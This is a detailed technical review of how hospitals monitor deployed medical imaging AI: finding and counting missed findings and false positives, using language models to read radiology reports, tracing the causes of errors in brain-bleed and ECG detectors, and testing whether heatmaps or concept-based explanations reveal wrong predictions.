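With a threshold of 0.5, sensitivity was 0.25 to 0.30 lower in the least stable group than in more stable ones, even though average confidence was highest in the least stable group. For collapsed lungs, one classifier's average confidence was 0.770 in the most stable group and 0.900 in the least stable.

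The classifiers also ranked diseased patients above healthy ones better in the least stable group than in the others. The diseased patients in that group scored too low for a threshold of 0.5, so the threshold again seems to be a poor fit. Patients in that group were also 11 years younger on average than those in the most stable group. Shu and colleagues resampled the groups to the same disease prevalence to check whether differences in prevalence explained the gap in sensitivity, and the gap remained. But this resampling would hardly change sensitivity anyway, because sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients.

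They suggest prioritizing the least stable 20% to 25% of images for review, which may be a poor use of a radiologist's time. The average confidences they report for diseased, healthy and all patients imply that about 20% of the most stable images showed edema, compared with about 3% of the least stable. If a classifier missed 18% of the edema in the stable group and 45% in the unstable one, a reviewer would find 3.6 misses per 100 stable images and 1.4 per 100 unstable ones. The risk score may therefore be more useful for deciding where to lower the threshold than which scans to re-read.

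### Estimating the errors outside the band

In the invented cohort, the uncertain negatives and the confident negatives each include 50 misses. Finding one takes about 6 reviews among the uncertain negatives and 165 among the confident ones. About one in four confident positives is wrong.

To find misses quickly, the hospital should start with the uncertain negatives. But if it re-reads only those, it will overestimate the primary model's sensitivity. It will count 900 true positives and 50 misses and calculate a sensitivity of 900 / 950, or 94.7%, when the true figure is 90%. Statisticians call this *partial verification bias*.

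To avoid it, the hospital can also re-read a random sample of the confident negatives and give each miss in the sample a weight equal to the size of the group divided by the number re-read. Suppose it re-reads all 300 uncertain negatives and a random 826 of the 8,260 confident ones. It should find about 50 misses in the first group and 5 in the sample:

estimated misses = (300 / 300) × 50 + (8,260 / 826) × 5 = 50 + 50 = 100

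Without the weights, the total would be 55. The same method works for false positives. A random sample of 94 of the 940 confident positives should contain about 24 false ones, each with a weight of 10.

*Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) presents a design of this kind for algorithms that search health records. Clinicians review every positive and a random sample of the negatives. For the invented cohort, the paper's formulas give a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 86% to 93%, assuming the reviewers make no mistakes.

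A smaller sample can be falsely reassuring. If the hospital re-read only 200 confident negatives, it would have a 29% chance of finding no misses. By Tang and colleagues' method, that result would still be compatible with up to about 150 misses in the whole group.

The best way to divide the reading depends on whether the hospital wants to find errors or count them. To estimate a total as precisely as possible, *Neyman allocation* assigns reviews to each group in proportion to

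N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the size of the group and p is the share of it that is wrong. If the hospital can re-read 1,000 negatives, this rule assigns about 150 reviews to the uncertain ones and 850 to the confident ones. A hospital that wanted to find as many misses as possible would re-read all 300 uncertain negatives first. Since p is unknown at the outset, Tang and colleagues estimate it from a small random pilot sample. In their simulations, the rule improved precision when misses were concentrated in some risk groups and made little difference when they weren't.

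An auditor can also sample the more suspicious cases within each group more often, then weight each sampled case by the inverse of its chance of selection. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested this on several kinds of data in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. On handwritten digits, 100 labels gave an estimate about as precise as 900 labels chosen at random. The gain was much smaller on photographs, where 750 labels gave about the same precision as 1,200 random ones. The weighting works only if every case has some chance of selection, however small, so it cannot correct an audit that samples only low-confidence cases.

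### What the Royal College of Radiologists asks hospitals to monitor

The Royal College of Radiologists asks departments to keep an inventory of their AI devices and put someone in charge of monitoring them. It asks them to monitor whether staff use each tool as intended (people), whether the tool receives all the relevant scans and returns results promptly (process), and whether its findings are accurate (product). To check accuracy, departments should regularly compare the tool's output with a reference standard, ideally pathology results or the patient's final outcome. They should also track how often the tool and the radiologists disagree, and look for changes in the patient population, differences between scanners and types of finding that the tool repeatedly misses.

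The guidance gives an example of an audit of a tool that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays. The audit starts in *shadow mode*, in which the tool runs but clinicians don't see its results. In the simple version, staff check every X-ray that the tool marked positive. This gives the positive predictive value but can't find cases the tool missed.

In the fuller version, software searches the radiologists' reports for pneumothorax and compares them with the tool's results, and an expert ideally settles each disagreement. This can catch a miss however confident the tool was, as long as the radiologist saw the pneumothorax. If the tool and the report both missed it, the audit counts the case as a true negative. Re-reading a random sample of the agreed negatives would find some of these cases, but the guidance leaves sample sizes to each department.

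The shadow phase also gives an *enhanced detection rate*, the share of all confirmed cases that the tool flagged and the original report missed. If there were 50 confirmed cases and the tool flagged 3 that the reports had missed, the rate would be 6%.

The department repeats the audit once clinicians can see the results. In the guidance's example, disagreement between the tool and the radiologists rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles. The department reviews the affected cases and monitors all pneumothorax detections more closely until it understands the cause. A change in the tool, the scanners, the patients or the radiologists could produce such a rise, so someone has to examine the disputed scans to find out which.

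## Finding the causes of false positives and missed findings

A hospital that has collected doubtful or disputed predictions can use them to work out why the primary model fails. It first needs a reference standard for each case. It then sorts the errors, for example by what the model mistook for disease or what kind of disease it missed. Each type of error suggests a possible cause, and the hospital has to test whether that cause is more common among errors than among comparable correct predictions. Finally, it checks the explanation on cases it didn't use to develop it.

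### Language models as readers of radiology reports

Like Chavoshi and colleagues, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract a reference standard from radiologists' reports. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, they used GPT-4 Turbo to monitor Aidoc's brain-bleed detector. Carey reports in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring* that the language model classified 199 of 200 reports correctly, 120 with a bleed and 79 without. The report it got wrong described an evolving fluid collection of mixed density.

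Other language models did much worse on the same task. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) had nine models read the reports of 29,766 head scans from 14 hospitals. One of the two best, Llama 3.3, recognized 85% of the reports that described a bleed and 72% of those that didn't. The team deliberately made the test hard by checking mostly reports that disagreed with the detector. They also asked the models about "intracranial" bleeding without telling them to exclude the scalp, so the models often counted scalp bruises. Since an audit also looks mainly at disagreements, a model's accuracy there should be closer to these figures than to 199 out of 200.

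The choice of language model also affects how good the detector appears to be. Flanders and colleagues scored one detector's results against four versions of the reference standard, using a correlation that is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.522 against the version made with GPT-4o alone and 0.571 against the version made by a majority vote of all nine models.

A language model that read every report perfectly would still reproduce the radiologists' mistakes. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* (2021) covers 4,946 scans from 18 hospitals. A neuroradiologist settled each disagreement between Aidoc's detector and the original report. Of 267 bleeds, the radiologists and the detector both found 205, only the radiologists found 33, and only the detector found 29. If the reports had been the reference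 standard, those 29 would have counted as false positives and made up about a quarter of the detector's false positives. If the radiologists and the detector missed bleeds independently, both would have missed about five more (33 × 29 / 205), and the number would be higher if the same bleeds are hard for both.

A report can also repeat the detector's mistake because the radiologist saw the detector's result before dictating. At the hospitals that Flanders and colleagues studied, radiologists had the result when they dictated. If a radiologist accepted a wrong result, the audit would count it as correct.

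Each disagreement between the detector and the language model's reading of the radiologist's report points to a mistake by the detector, the radiologist or the language model. Aidoc's *Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring* summarizes a test on 11,999 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The detector and the language model disagreed on 373. In 111 of these, the detector had flagged a clot but the report apparently didn't mention one. The system sent alerts for 29 of the 111 because no radiologist had engaged with the detector's result. Radiologists found four missed clots among those 29, or about one for every seven alerts.

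### What brain-bleed detectors mistake for blood

Emily Mungovan and colleagues reviewed every scan that a commercial detector flagged during 2024 in a network of emergency departments, except scans made overnight. Aidoc's summary of the work lists what the detector usually mistook for fresh blood: calcium deposits, changes after surgery, tumors that weren't bleeding, and artifacts caused by movement or dense bone. Heat maps helped the radiologists see which region had triggered the alert.

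The detector flagged 632 of 14,707 scans, and 243 of those flags (38.4%) were false. The positive predictive value was therefore 61.6%, not the 72.2% in Aidoc's summary, which would mean about 176 false positives. Carey's *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH* gives the same inconsistent figures for the team's conference talk, so the mistake probably comes from the researchers' own abstract.

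*Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026) counted each type of mistake that version 1.0 of RAPID ICH, a commercial detector, made on 844 scans from a Danish emergency department. Of these scans, 63 had a bleed. The detector found 55 of the bleeds and raised 203 false positives.

| What the detector took for a bleed | False positives | Share |
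|---|---|---|
| Thickening of the dura, the brain's outer membrane | 71 | 35% |
| Calcium in the choroid plexus, which makes brain fluid | 58 | 29% |
| Changes after surgery, or tumors | 24 | 12% |
| Everything else | 50 | 25% |

Image artifacts would probably have accounted for more of the errors if the team hadn't excluded scans with severe ones. Calcium deposits become more common with age, and the median age here was 67, so the mix of causes might differ at a hospital with younger patients.

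Seven of the eight missed bleeds were at most about 6 millimetres across. A round bleed of that size has a volume of about 0.1 millilitres, below the tool's stated minimum of 0.4 millilitres, so these misses reflect a known limit of the tool.

Radiologists' impressions can also suggest types of error. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, Del Gaizo (2026) surveyed 65 users of another detector. Many blamed its false positives on calcium and artifacts, and only 12 found false positives infrequent enough to be acceptable.

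A feature that appears in many false positives doesn't necessarily cause them, because it may be nearly as common in scans that the model read correctly. Suppose that half of the 540 false positives in the invented cohort contain calcium, and so do 40% of the 8,460 healthy scans that the model called negative. The false-positive rate would be 7.4% for healthy scans with calcium (270 of 3,654) and 5.1% for those without (270 of 5,346). If calcium had no effect, the model would still have flagged about 185 of the healthy scans with calcium, so retraining that removed the effect completely would prevent only about 85 of the 540 false positives.

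### Features linked to false positives at 37 practices

Rohren and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with data from 37 US radiology practices. Between December 2023 and May 2024, Aidoc's detector processed 332,809 head scans and flagged 13,569 of them (4.1%). Radiologists reviewed a random 200 of the flagged scans, or 1.5%. The detector and the reports disagreed on 80 of the 200. Carey's breakdown implies that 7 of these were bleeds the radiologist had missed, 1 was an error by the language model, and 72 were false positives. (Carey gives the first two as percentages of the disagreements, but they fit only as percentages of all 200 scans.)

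The team used a regression to estimate how each feature changed the odds that a flag was false. If 30% of flags are false, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. An *odds ratio* of 2 would double that to 0.86, which corresponds to 46% false. The table applies each reported odds ratio to the same 30% starting point and gives an approximate 95% confidence interval, calculated from the ratio and its p-value.

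| Feature | Odds ratio | Implied 95% interval | False flags, if 30% without the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips scanner (compared with GE) | 6.97 | 1.9 to 25 | 75% |
| Image artifacts | 3.79 | 1.1 to 13 | 62% |
| Mass effect (displaced brain tissue) | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.77 | 7% |
| Midline shift (brain pushed across the center) | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.68 | 3% |

The intervals are wide because the sample is small. The true odds ratio for Philips scanners could plausibly be 2 or 20. This evidence is enough reason for a hospital to look into its Philips scans, but not to set a policy on them.

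Mass effect and midline shift usually indicate something large inside the skull, so it makes sense that flags on scans with these findings are more often right. The findings help identify trustworthy flags, but they don't explain why other flags are false.

The scanner result may partly reflect how common bleeds were among the patients. Rohren and colleagues compared false flags with true flags, so anything that makes bleeds rarer raises the odds that a flag is false. For the invented model, those odds are 0.6 (540 false flags to 900 true ones) at a prevalence of 10% and 6.6 (594 to 90) at 1%, an odds ratio of 11 with no change in the model. If bleeds were rarer at the practices with Philips scanners, that could explain some of the 6.97. A better comparison would divide the false positives from each make of scanner by all the scans from that make that show no bleed. A language model could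 label the scans using their reports.

The artifact result may not hold for other products. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model* (2023) reports no relevant difference in another detector's performance between scans with and without artifacts, though it covered only 435 scans. All 200 scans in the Aidoc evaluation were ones the detector had flagged, so they can't be used to determine why it misses bleeds.

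### Automated searches for groups with many errors

A regression can test only the features that someone thought to record. *Slice discovery* is an automated search for groups of similar cases, or slices, in which a model makes unusually many errors. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) describes software that does this for chest X-rays. The software converts each image, its report and its technical data into a list of numbers, then groups cases that have similar numbers, the same true label and the same prediction. To describe a group of errors, it looks for words that are more common in the group's reports than in the reports of correctly classified cases from the same class.

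The team tested the software on classifiers that they had deliberately trained badly. One had seen very few side-view X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, so it tended to miss the condition from that angle. The team measured what share of the ten most typical cases in a slice had the planted flaw. The share was 62% when the software used images alone and 91% when it used only the technical data, compared with 30% for errors that the team hadn't sorted into slices. The technical data record the angle of the X-ray, which makes the 91% less impressive. When the planted flaw was wrong labels, only three of seven combinations of data did better than the unsorted errors. The team also reported the best of up to five slices in each run, which an auditor couldn't identify without already knowing the flaw.

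Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, searched for flaws that nobody had planted. They measured how much of each X-ray consists of coarse patterns and how much of fine detail, then grouped images with a similar balance. Images that fitted no group of ten or more were pooled as outliers. They trained a network on Stanford X-rays to detect fluid around the lungs and tested it on another collection. A diseased image scored above a healthy one 83.5% of the time in the whole test set, but only 64.5% of the time among the outliers. When they split the whole test set by age, sex or direction of the X-ray beam, every group scored between 82.4% and 86.3% on the same measure.

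The outliers are a useful warning of errors, but they don't show what caused them. Across three conditions and three outside collections, the network did worse on the outliers in seven of nine tests and better in the other two. The outliers are a mixture of unusual images, and Halimi and colleagues found no visible or demographic difference that readily explained the errors. A hospital could send the outliers for review, but it couldn't tell the developer what to fix.

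### Testing explanations for missed heart-rhythm cases

Altman (2026) tested explanations unusually strictly in *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance*. In Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome, an extra electrical pathway activates part of the heart too early. On a heart tracing (ECG), this usually widens the QRS complex, the spike that marks each beat. Altman trained a system to find the pattern in 66,951 recordings from Germany and China, 142 of which had it. Among the 115 positive recordings used for development, the system found 80 and missed 35. It also produced 25 false positives.

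One explanation was that the system misses cases in which the QRS is barely widened. Altman's own measuring software supported this, with a median width of 76.5 milliseconds for missed cases and 118 for detected ones in the German recordings, but it also gave physically impossible widths for 9 of the 57 cases. A widely used open-source tool gave the opposite result, with 136.5 milliseconds for missed cases and 96 for detected ones. The pattern distorts the start of the QRS, which software must locate to measure the width. The ECG machine had separately calculated widths for the German recordings, and these confirmed that the QRS was narrower in missed cases, at 103 milliseconds compared with 140 in detected ones. With only the open-source tool, Altman would have reported that the QRS was wider in missed cases, and could have found a plausible medical reason for it.

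Altman ran twelve tests. If none of the explanations were true and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one p-value fell below 0.05. Altman corrected for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. After this correction, only the machine-measured QRS width remained significant.

Another explanation was that a second heart condition hides the pattern. Five of the 14 missed German cases had a condition that distorts the QRS, compared with 2 of the 43 detected cases (odds ratio 11.4). The p-value was 0.007 before correction and 0.073 after, so Altman called this a promising but unconfirmed signal.

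A third possibility was that the labels were wrong. But labels that no human had confirmed were less common among the missed cases (9 of 14, or 64%) than among all the German cases (44 of 57, or 77%).

The Chinese recordings lacked the data needed for most of these tests, so 21 of the 35 misses remain unexplained. The machine's measurements were independent of Altman's software but came from the same patients, so the link with QRS width still needs checking in new patients.

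### Model errors, label errors and borderline cases

Some of the system's false positives may have been correct. Five of the 25 had a separate diagnostic code for early activation of the heart's main chambers, which Altman's definition of a positive case didn't include. A sixth was labeled Wolff-Parkinson-White with a likelihood of 50%, but Altman required 100%. If all six counted as correct, the share of correct positive calls would rise from 76% to 82%. Altman didn't claim that all six patients had the pattern, because confirming it would take an expert reading of each tracing.

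Reports can produce wrong labels too. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues ran a rib-fracture detector on 23,251 emergency X-rays without showing clinicians the results. They labeled the X-rays using software that searched the reports for key phrases. The team says the software agreed with a manual reading for 193 of 200 reports, although their table adds up to 189. By these labels, only 24% of the detector's positive calls were right. But the team also reviewed 11 cases in which the detector had marked a fracture that the report didn't mention, and CT scans confirmed some of these fractures. The team chose these cases partly because a CT scan was available, so they don't show how many of the 1,357 apparent false positives were real fractures.

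A hospital can separate errors from borderline cases by having two experts re-read each disputed scan without seeing the model's answer or the original report. If both experts agree with the model, the label was probably wrong, and if both disagree with it, the model was probably wrong. If the experts disagree with each other, the case may be borderline, and retraining the model on a forced yes-or-no label could do harm.

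Few of the Danish false positives seem to have been borderline. The two neuroradiologists agreed on 842 of the 844 scans before any discussion. A first-year trainee had only 72 false positives, so the trainee must have correctly read at least 131 of the 203 scans that the detector wrongly flagged.

A report can be ambiguous even when the scan is clear. Flanders and colleagues set aside 236 of the 1,726 reports they checked (14%) because the wording was unclear or incomplete. Some conclusions amounted to "no change", which means little without the previous report. Looking at the images again might settle many of these cases.

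### Whether fixing the cause reduces errors

The aim of finding these causes is to change, for example, the training data, the threshold or the scans that the hospital sends to the model, and then to measure whether errors fall. *Examining Deployment and Refinement of the VIOLA-AI Intracranial Hemorrhage Model* (Liu, Nesvold and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Oslo. For three months in 2024, radiologists reviewed a brain-bleed detector's results on a hospital platform called NeoMedSys and corrected its errors. The developers then retrained the detector with 40 of the newly annotated scans.

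The team compared three versions on bleeds from the study period and on a separate set of older ones. The counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

| Version | Main addition to the training data | Study bleeds found (of 154) | False positives (of 150) | Older bleeds found (of 70) | False positives (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Public scans | 122 | 29 | 59 | 23 |
| 2 | More public scans and older local ones | 128 | 17 | 69 | 9 |
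| 3 | 40 scans annotated on the platform | 139 | 16 | 70 | 15 |

Sensitivity rose from 79.2% to 90.3% overall, but part of that gain came with version 2, before the developers used any of the radiologists' corrections. Version 3, which used them, raised sensitivity from 83.1% to 90.3% by finding 11 more bleeds. This gain is uncertain because the team doesn't say whether it kept the 40 retraining scans out of the 154 test cases. Among the older bleeds, which the team did keep separate from the retraining scans, version 3 found one more than version 2.

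The effect on false positives is also unclear. Both tests used the same 150 healthy scans, but version 2 had 17 false positives in one and 9 in the other. Depending on which figure is right, retraining removed one false positive or added six. The team had picked these scans because earlier versions tended to get them wrong, which makes those versions look worse than they would in ordinary use.

Retraining may not have been the only remedy. The missed bleeds that the team illustrated scored roughly 0.2 to 0.4, below the threshold of 0.5. A lower threshold would have caught them, but with an unknown number of extra false positives. A clinician who reviewed scores in that range would also have caught them.

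A hospital that buys its detector usually has to wait for the vendor to fix it. The makers of RAPID ICH have since released version 3.0, which had a sensitivity of 96.8% and a specificity of 100% at regulatory clearance. Those figures may not hold in the Danish hospital, where version 1.0's sensitivity fell from 89.9% at clearance to 87.3%, and its specificity from 94.3% to 74%. Antulov and colleagues wanted to run both versions on the same scans, but the product doesn't allow it. Tombach and colleagues were able to compare the initial and current versions of the Siemens Healthineers detector on the same scans.

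Hospitals can change the threshold sooner if the vendor allows it. The breast-screening site whose recall rate had tripled lowered it by changing the threshold, although a recall rate doesn't show whether the tool missed more cancers. Switching a detector off for one make of scanner is even simpler, but it also removes the correct alerts. If 75% of the flags on Philips scanners were false, the other 25% would still be real bleeds.

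## Whether explanations of a prediction reveal that it is wrong

A clinician could in principle use an explanation of a single prediction to catch an error on the spot, without the batch of cases with known answers that a search for the causes of errors needs. The most common kind of explanation is a heatmap of the parts of the scan that most influenced the score. If the heatmap for a pneumonia alert highlights the patient's shoulder, a radiologist has a reason to doubt the alert. This works only if explanations of wrong predictions look different from explanations of right ones and clinicians notice the difference.

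### How the explanations are made

*Grad-CAM* draws a heatmap from the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position. In one chest X-ray network that Chapagai and colleagues tested, this layer divides the image into 10 × 10 cells and computes 1,024 features for each. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how strongly it raises the score for the disease, adds up the weighted features in each cell and shows the cells with positive totals. In networks of this type, the totals (before Grad-CAM drops the negative ones) follow a simple rule:

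sum of all cell totals = number of cells × (z − b)

where z is the logit for the disease and b is a constant. If z − b is 3, the 100 cells add up to 300. The map therefore shows where the evidence lies, but it is the same evidence that produced the score.

*LIME* doesn't need access to the network's internals. It splits the scan into patches, blanks out random sets of them and records the score of each altered copy. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of the patches, that minimizes

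L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the network, L measures how far the simple model's scores are from the network's, π gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and Ω penalizes complicated explanations. The patches with the largest weights light up. *SHAP* starts from the difference between the scan's score and the average score of some background scans, then divides that difference among the pixels.

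A *counterfactual* image shows how the scan would have to change for the classifier's prediction to change. One method, Latent Shift, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. Latent Shift gradually changes the code to lower the classifier's score and plays the rebuilt images as a short looping video. If the classifier has mistaken an implanted port for a tumor, the port shrinks in the video.

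*Concepts* are features that a person can name, such as "tumor" or "edge of the gland". One way to find them is to train a *sparse autoencoder* on the network's internal activity. It re-expresses the numbers in a layer, h, as a longer list, z, in which nearly all entries are zero. In the standard form, training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where ĥ is the version of h rebuilt from z, and λ sets how strongly training favors zeros. Researchers then check where in the image each entry is active and name it if the region matches a known structure.

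### Heatmaps as error detectors at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US. They tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of up to 12 findings per X-ray. Between 47% and 66% of the "yes" decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the site.

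The team measured how plausible each heatmap was by its *anatomical enrichment*:

E = (share of the heat that falls on the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

E is 1 when heat is spread evenly over the image. If the chest covers half the image and 80% of the heat falls on it, E is 1.6, which was about the median for the convolutional network's positive calls.

Before the analysis, the team hypothesized that heatmaps for the same finding would be less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital, that false positives would have less concentrated heatmaps than true positives, and that adding enrichment to the model's confidence would improve error detection at new hospitals.

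The first hypothesis held only for the convolutional network, whose heatmaps were less concentrated for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. The transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated in some cases and less in others. A hospital could therefore use heatmaps to notice that its scans differ from the training data, but not to tell whether the predictions have become less reliable.

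The table covers the other two hypotheses, for positive calls only. The first two columns of numbers give the error-detection AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The last column gives the change from adding enrichment to a detector, fitted on NIH patients, that combined the margin with the agreement between an X-ray and its mirror image.

| Site and network | Margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
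|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, convolutional | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| NIH, transformer | 0.660 | 0.524 | 0.000 |
| Stanford, convolutional | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Stanford, transformer | 0.656 | 0.536 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi, convolutional | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi, transformer | 0.681 | 0.522 | +0.002 |

The margin scored 0.646 to 0.685 in five of the six tests and was the best single measure in each of them. Enrichment was close to chance in every test except that of the convolutional network in Hanoi. The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding enrichment in any test.

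In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive calls were false. Keeping only the half with the largest margins would have lowered that share to 42.1%, and keeping only the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it to 50.3%.

Heatmaps did not reveal which predictions were wrong, because they looked as plausible for wrong predictions as for correct ones. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive predictions had an enrichment below 1. A false positive usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so the heatmap highlights the chest whether or not the prediction is correct.

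Enrichment is a crude measure because it counts heat on a chest drain the same as heat on a tumor. Checking whether the heat falls on the disease itself would be stricter, but it would make many correct predictions look doubtful. When the convolutional network correctly detected a finding that radiologists had outlined at Stanford, the hottest point lay outside the outline 31% of the time.

### Why adding enrichment made the detector worse in Hanoi

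At the NIH, the convolutional network's predictions were wrong slightly more often when their heatmaps were more concentrated, so the combined detector learned to rate those predictions as more likely to be wrong. In Hanoi, predictions with more concentrated heatmaps were more often right, and the detector's AUROC fell from 0.669 to 0.646. Chapagai and colleagues call this a reversal, but the relation at the NIH was weak enough to be chance (AUROC 0.484, interval 0.468 to 0.502). The relation changed in the same direction with LIME and SHAP heatmaps, so the change isn't specific to Grad-CAM.

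Much of the change probably came from the mix of findings. The convolutional network's heatmaps were more concentrated for enlarged hearts (median enrichment 1.94 at the NIH) than for infiltration, a hazy area in the lung (1.44). If its calls of enlarged hearts are right more often at one hospital, high enrichment will seem to indicate correctness there, even if enrichment can't separate right from wrong calls of enlarged hearts. Within single findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

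The team also refitted the detector with labels from Hanoi. Enrichment now counted in favor of a prediction, but the AUROC rose by only 0.009, and the interval for that increase included zero.

### Missed findings and thresholds at a new hospital

Among negative calls, the convolutional network's heatmaps were more concentrated for missed findings than for healthy patients. Low enrichment therefore indicated a correct negative, with an AUROC of 0.649 at the NIH, 0.700 at Stanford and 0.779 in Hanoi. A missed finding often leaves strong evidence in one place, but not quite enough to reach the threshold. The margin already captures most of this, with AUROCs of 0.830, 0.697 and 0.842 at the same three sites.

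Adding enrichment with the weights fitted at the NIH raised the AUROC for missed findings by less than 0.01 for both networks. Refitting the weights with local labels gave larger gains, of 0.030 for the convolutional network and 0.052 for the transformer at Stanford, and 0.024 for the convolutional network in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues added this analysis after the planned ones. Refitting also requires labeled cases from each hospital, which they think the hospital would do better to use for adjusting its thresholds.

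The results for edema at Stanford support that advice. With its NIH threshold unchanged, the convolutional network found only about 1 of the 121 X-rays with edema (a sensitivity of 0.008), and the transformer found none. Both networks still ranked X-rays with edema above those without it fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.76, so lower thresholds would have caught many of the missed cases.

A product that shows heatmaps only with its positive calls would have shown Stanford's radiologists almost no heatmaps. The problem also affected findings other than edema. The convolutional network's sensitivity for enlarged hearts fell from 0.409 to 0.136, while the transformer's sensitivity for collapsed areas of lung rose from 0.495 to 0.700. A local sample of labeled X-rays would make these changes easy to find.

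### A contrary result on lung cancer scans

Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, were more hopeful about heatmaps. They trained three networks to recognize lung cancer on CT images and used LIME to explain the predictions. They report that the highlighted patches lay mostly outside the lungs in every wrong prediction, but were concentrated on the lungs in correct ones.

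The reported accuracies are consistent with a test set of 144 images, which would mean only 14 errors across all three networks. The paper also doesn't report how many correct predictions had heat outside the lungs or whether confidence would have caught the same errors, so an auditor can't tell how many unnecessary flags the heatmaps would raise or whether they would add anything to the confidence scores.

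Another reason for caution is that the LIME maps of Poudel and Veksler's three networks correlated at only 0.22 to 0.25, even though the networks' predictions correlated at 0.99 or higher. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached the same answers in different ways. But LIME itself could account for some of the disagreement, because Chapagai and colleagues found that its enrichment scores correlated only weakly with those of Grad-CAM and SHAP for the same convolutional network.

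### Concepts as error detectors

*Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) provides the best evidence that an explanation method can detect errors. Ma, Peng and colleagues studied networks that outline tumors, and counted an outline as a failure if it overlapped too little with the true one. They trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of the network, and each autoencoder turned 768 numbers into 1,536 possible concepts. When the network failed, fewer concepts were active, and the active ones were weaker. In one example, a concept that matched tumors was strongly active in a successful case and barely active in a failed one.

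The team then trained a second program to predict failures from the concepts, using scans for which the true outline was known. They tested it on 158 prostate scans from a collection not used to train either program. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.736, compared with 0.480 to 0.531 for four measures of the network's confidence.

The comparison was partly unfair because the concept detector, unlike the confidence measures, was trained on labeled failures. A program trained on the same failures with confidence as its input might also have done better than chance. Outlining also differs from a yes-or-no diagnosis because an outline comes from thousands of pixel scores, and a single summary of them may be a poor measure of confidence. For example, the highest pixel probability would be nearly the same for every scan if the network always gives at least one pixel a probability close to 1.

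The detector's success also doesn't depend entirely on people understanding it. Ma and colleagues report that some of the concepts that best predicted failure had no meaning a person could recognize. For a hospital, the bigger obstacle is getting access to the network's internal activity, which a vendor would have to expose.

In *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts*, Nguyen, Li and Peng (2025) used concepts to detect wrong predictions on photographs and satellite images. For each category, they listed 10 to 25 visual features, such as "humps on back" for a camel. A model trained on pairs of images and captions scored how well each feature matched the image. If each category has ten features and nine of the ten best matches belong to "camel", the simpler of the method's two versions answers "camel" with a confidence of 0.9. The other version gives more weight to the best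 matches.

On small photographs in ten categories, the second version's AUROC was 0.890, compared with 0.889 for plain confidence. The simpler version had a lower AUROC, 0.873, but with a cut-off that accepted 95% of the correct predictions, it accepted 51% of the wrong ones, compared with 59% for plain confidence. The gains were larger on satellite images, where the AUROC for the weaker of two networks rose from 0.617 to 0.690.

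| Test | Plain confidence (AUROC) | Explanation signal (AUROC) | What the signal requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chapagai and colleagues, positive calls at new hospitals | 0.607 to 0.685 | 0.487 to 0.618 | A heatmap and an outline of the chest |
| Ma and colleagues, tumor outlines on unseen prostate scans | 0.480 to 0.531 | 0.736 | Internal activity and labeled failures |
| Nguyen and colleagues, photographs in 1,000 categories | 0.794 | 0.809 | An image-and-text model and lists of features |

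Nguyen and colleagues' method also chooses the answer, so it is a different classifier with its own confidence score. On the photographs in 1,000 categories, it was right 63% of the time, compared with 58% for the standard method. The test therefore doesn't show that concepts can be used to check the answers of a classifier a hospital already uses.

### What clinicians do with explanations

A radiologist might notice things in a heatmap or a counterfactual that an automatic score misses. *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) reports an early test in which two radiologists rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that each of 240 positive predictions was correct. Half of the predictions were false. The radiologists rated each prediction twice, once with three kinds of heatmap and once with a counterfactual video.

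With the video, readers' confidence in true positives rose by 0.15 points on average (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives hardly changed (+0.04, p = 0.57), though it should have fallen. The video worked best for masses, where confidence rose by 0.25 for true positives and fell by 0.15 for false positives. The study had no condition without explanations, so it can't show whether either kind of explanation was better than none.

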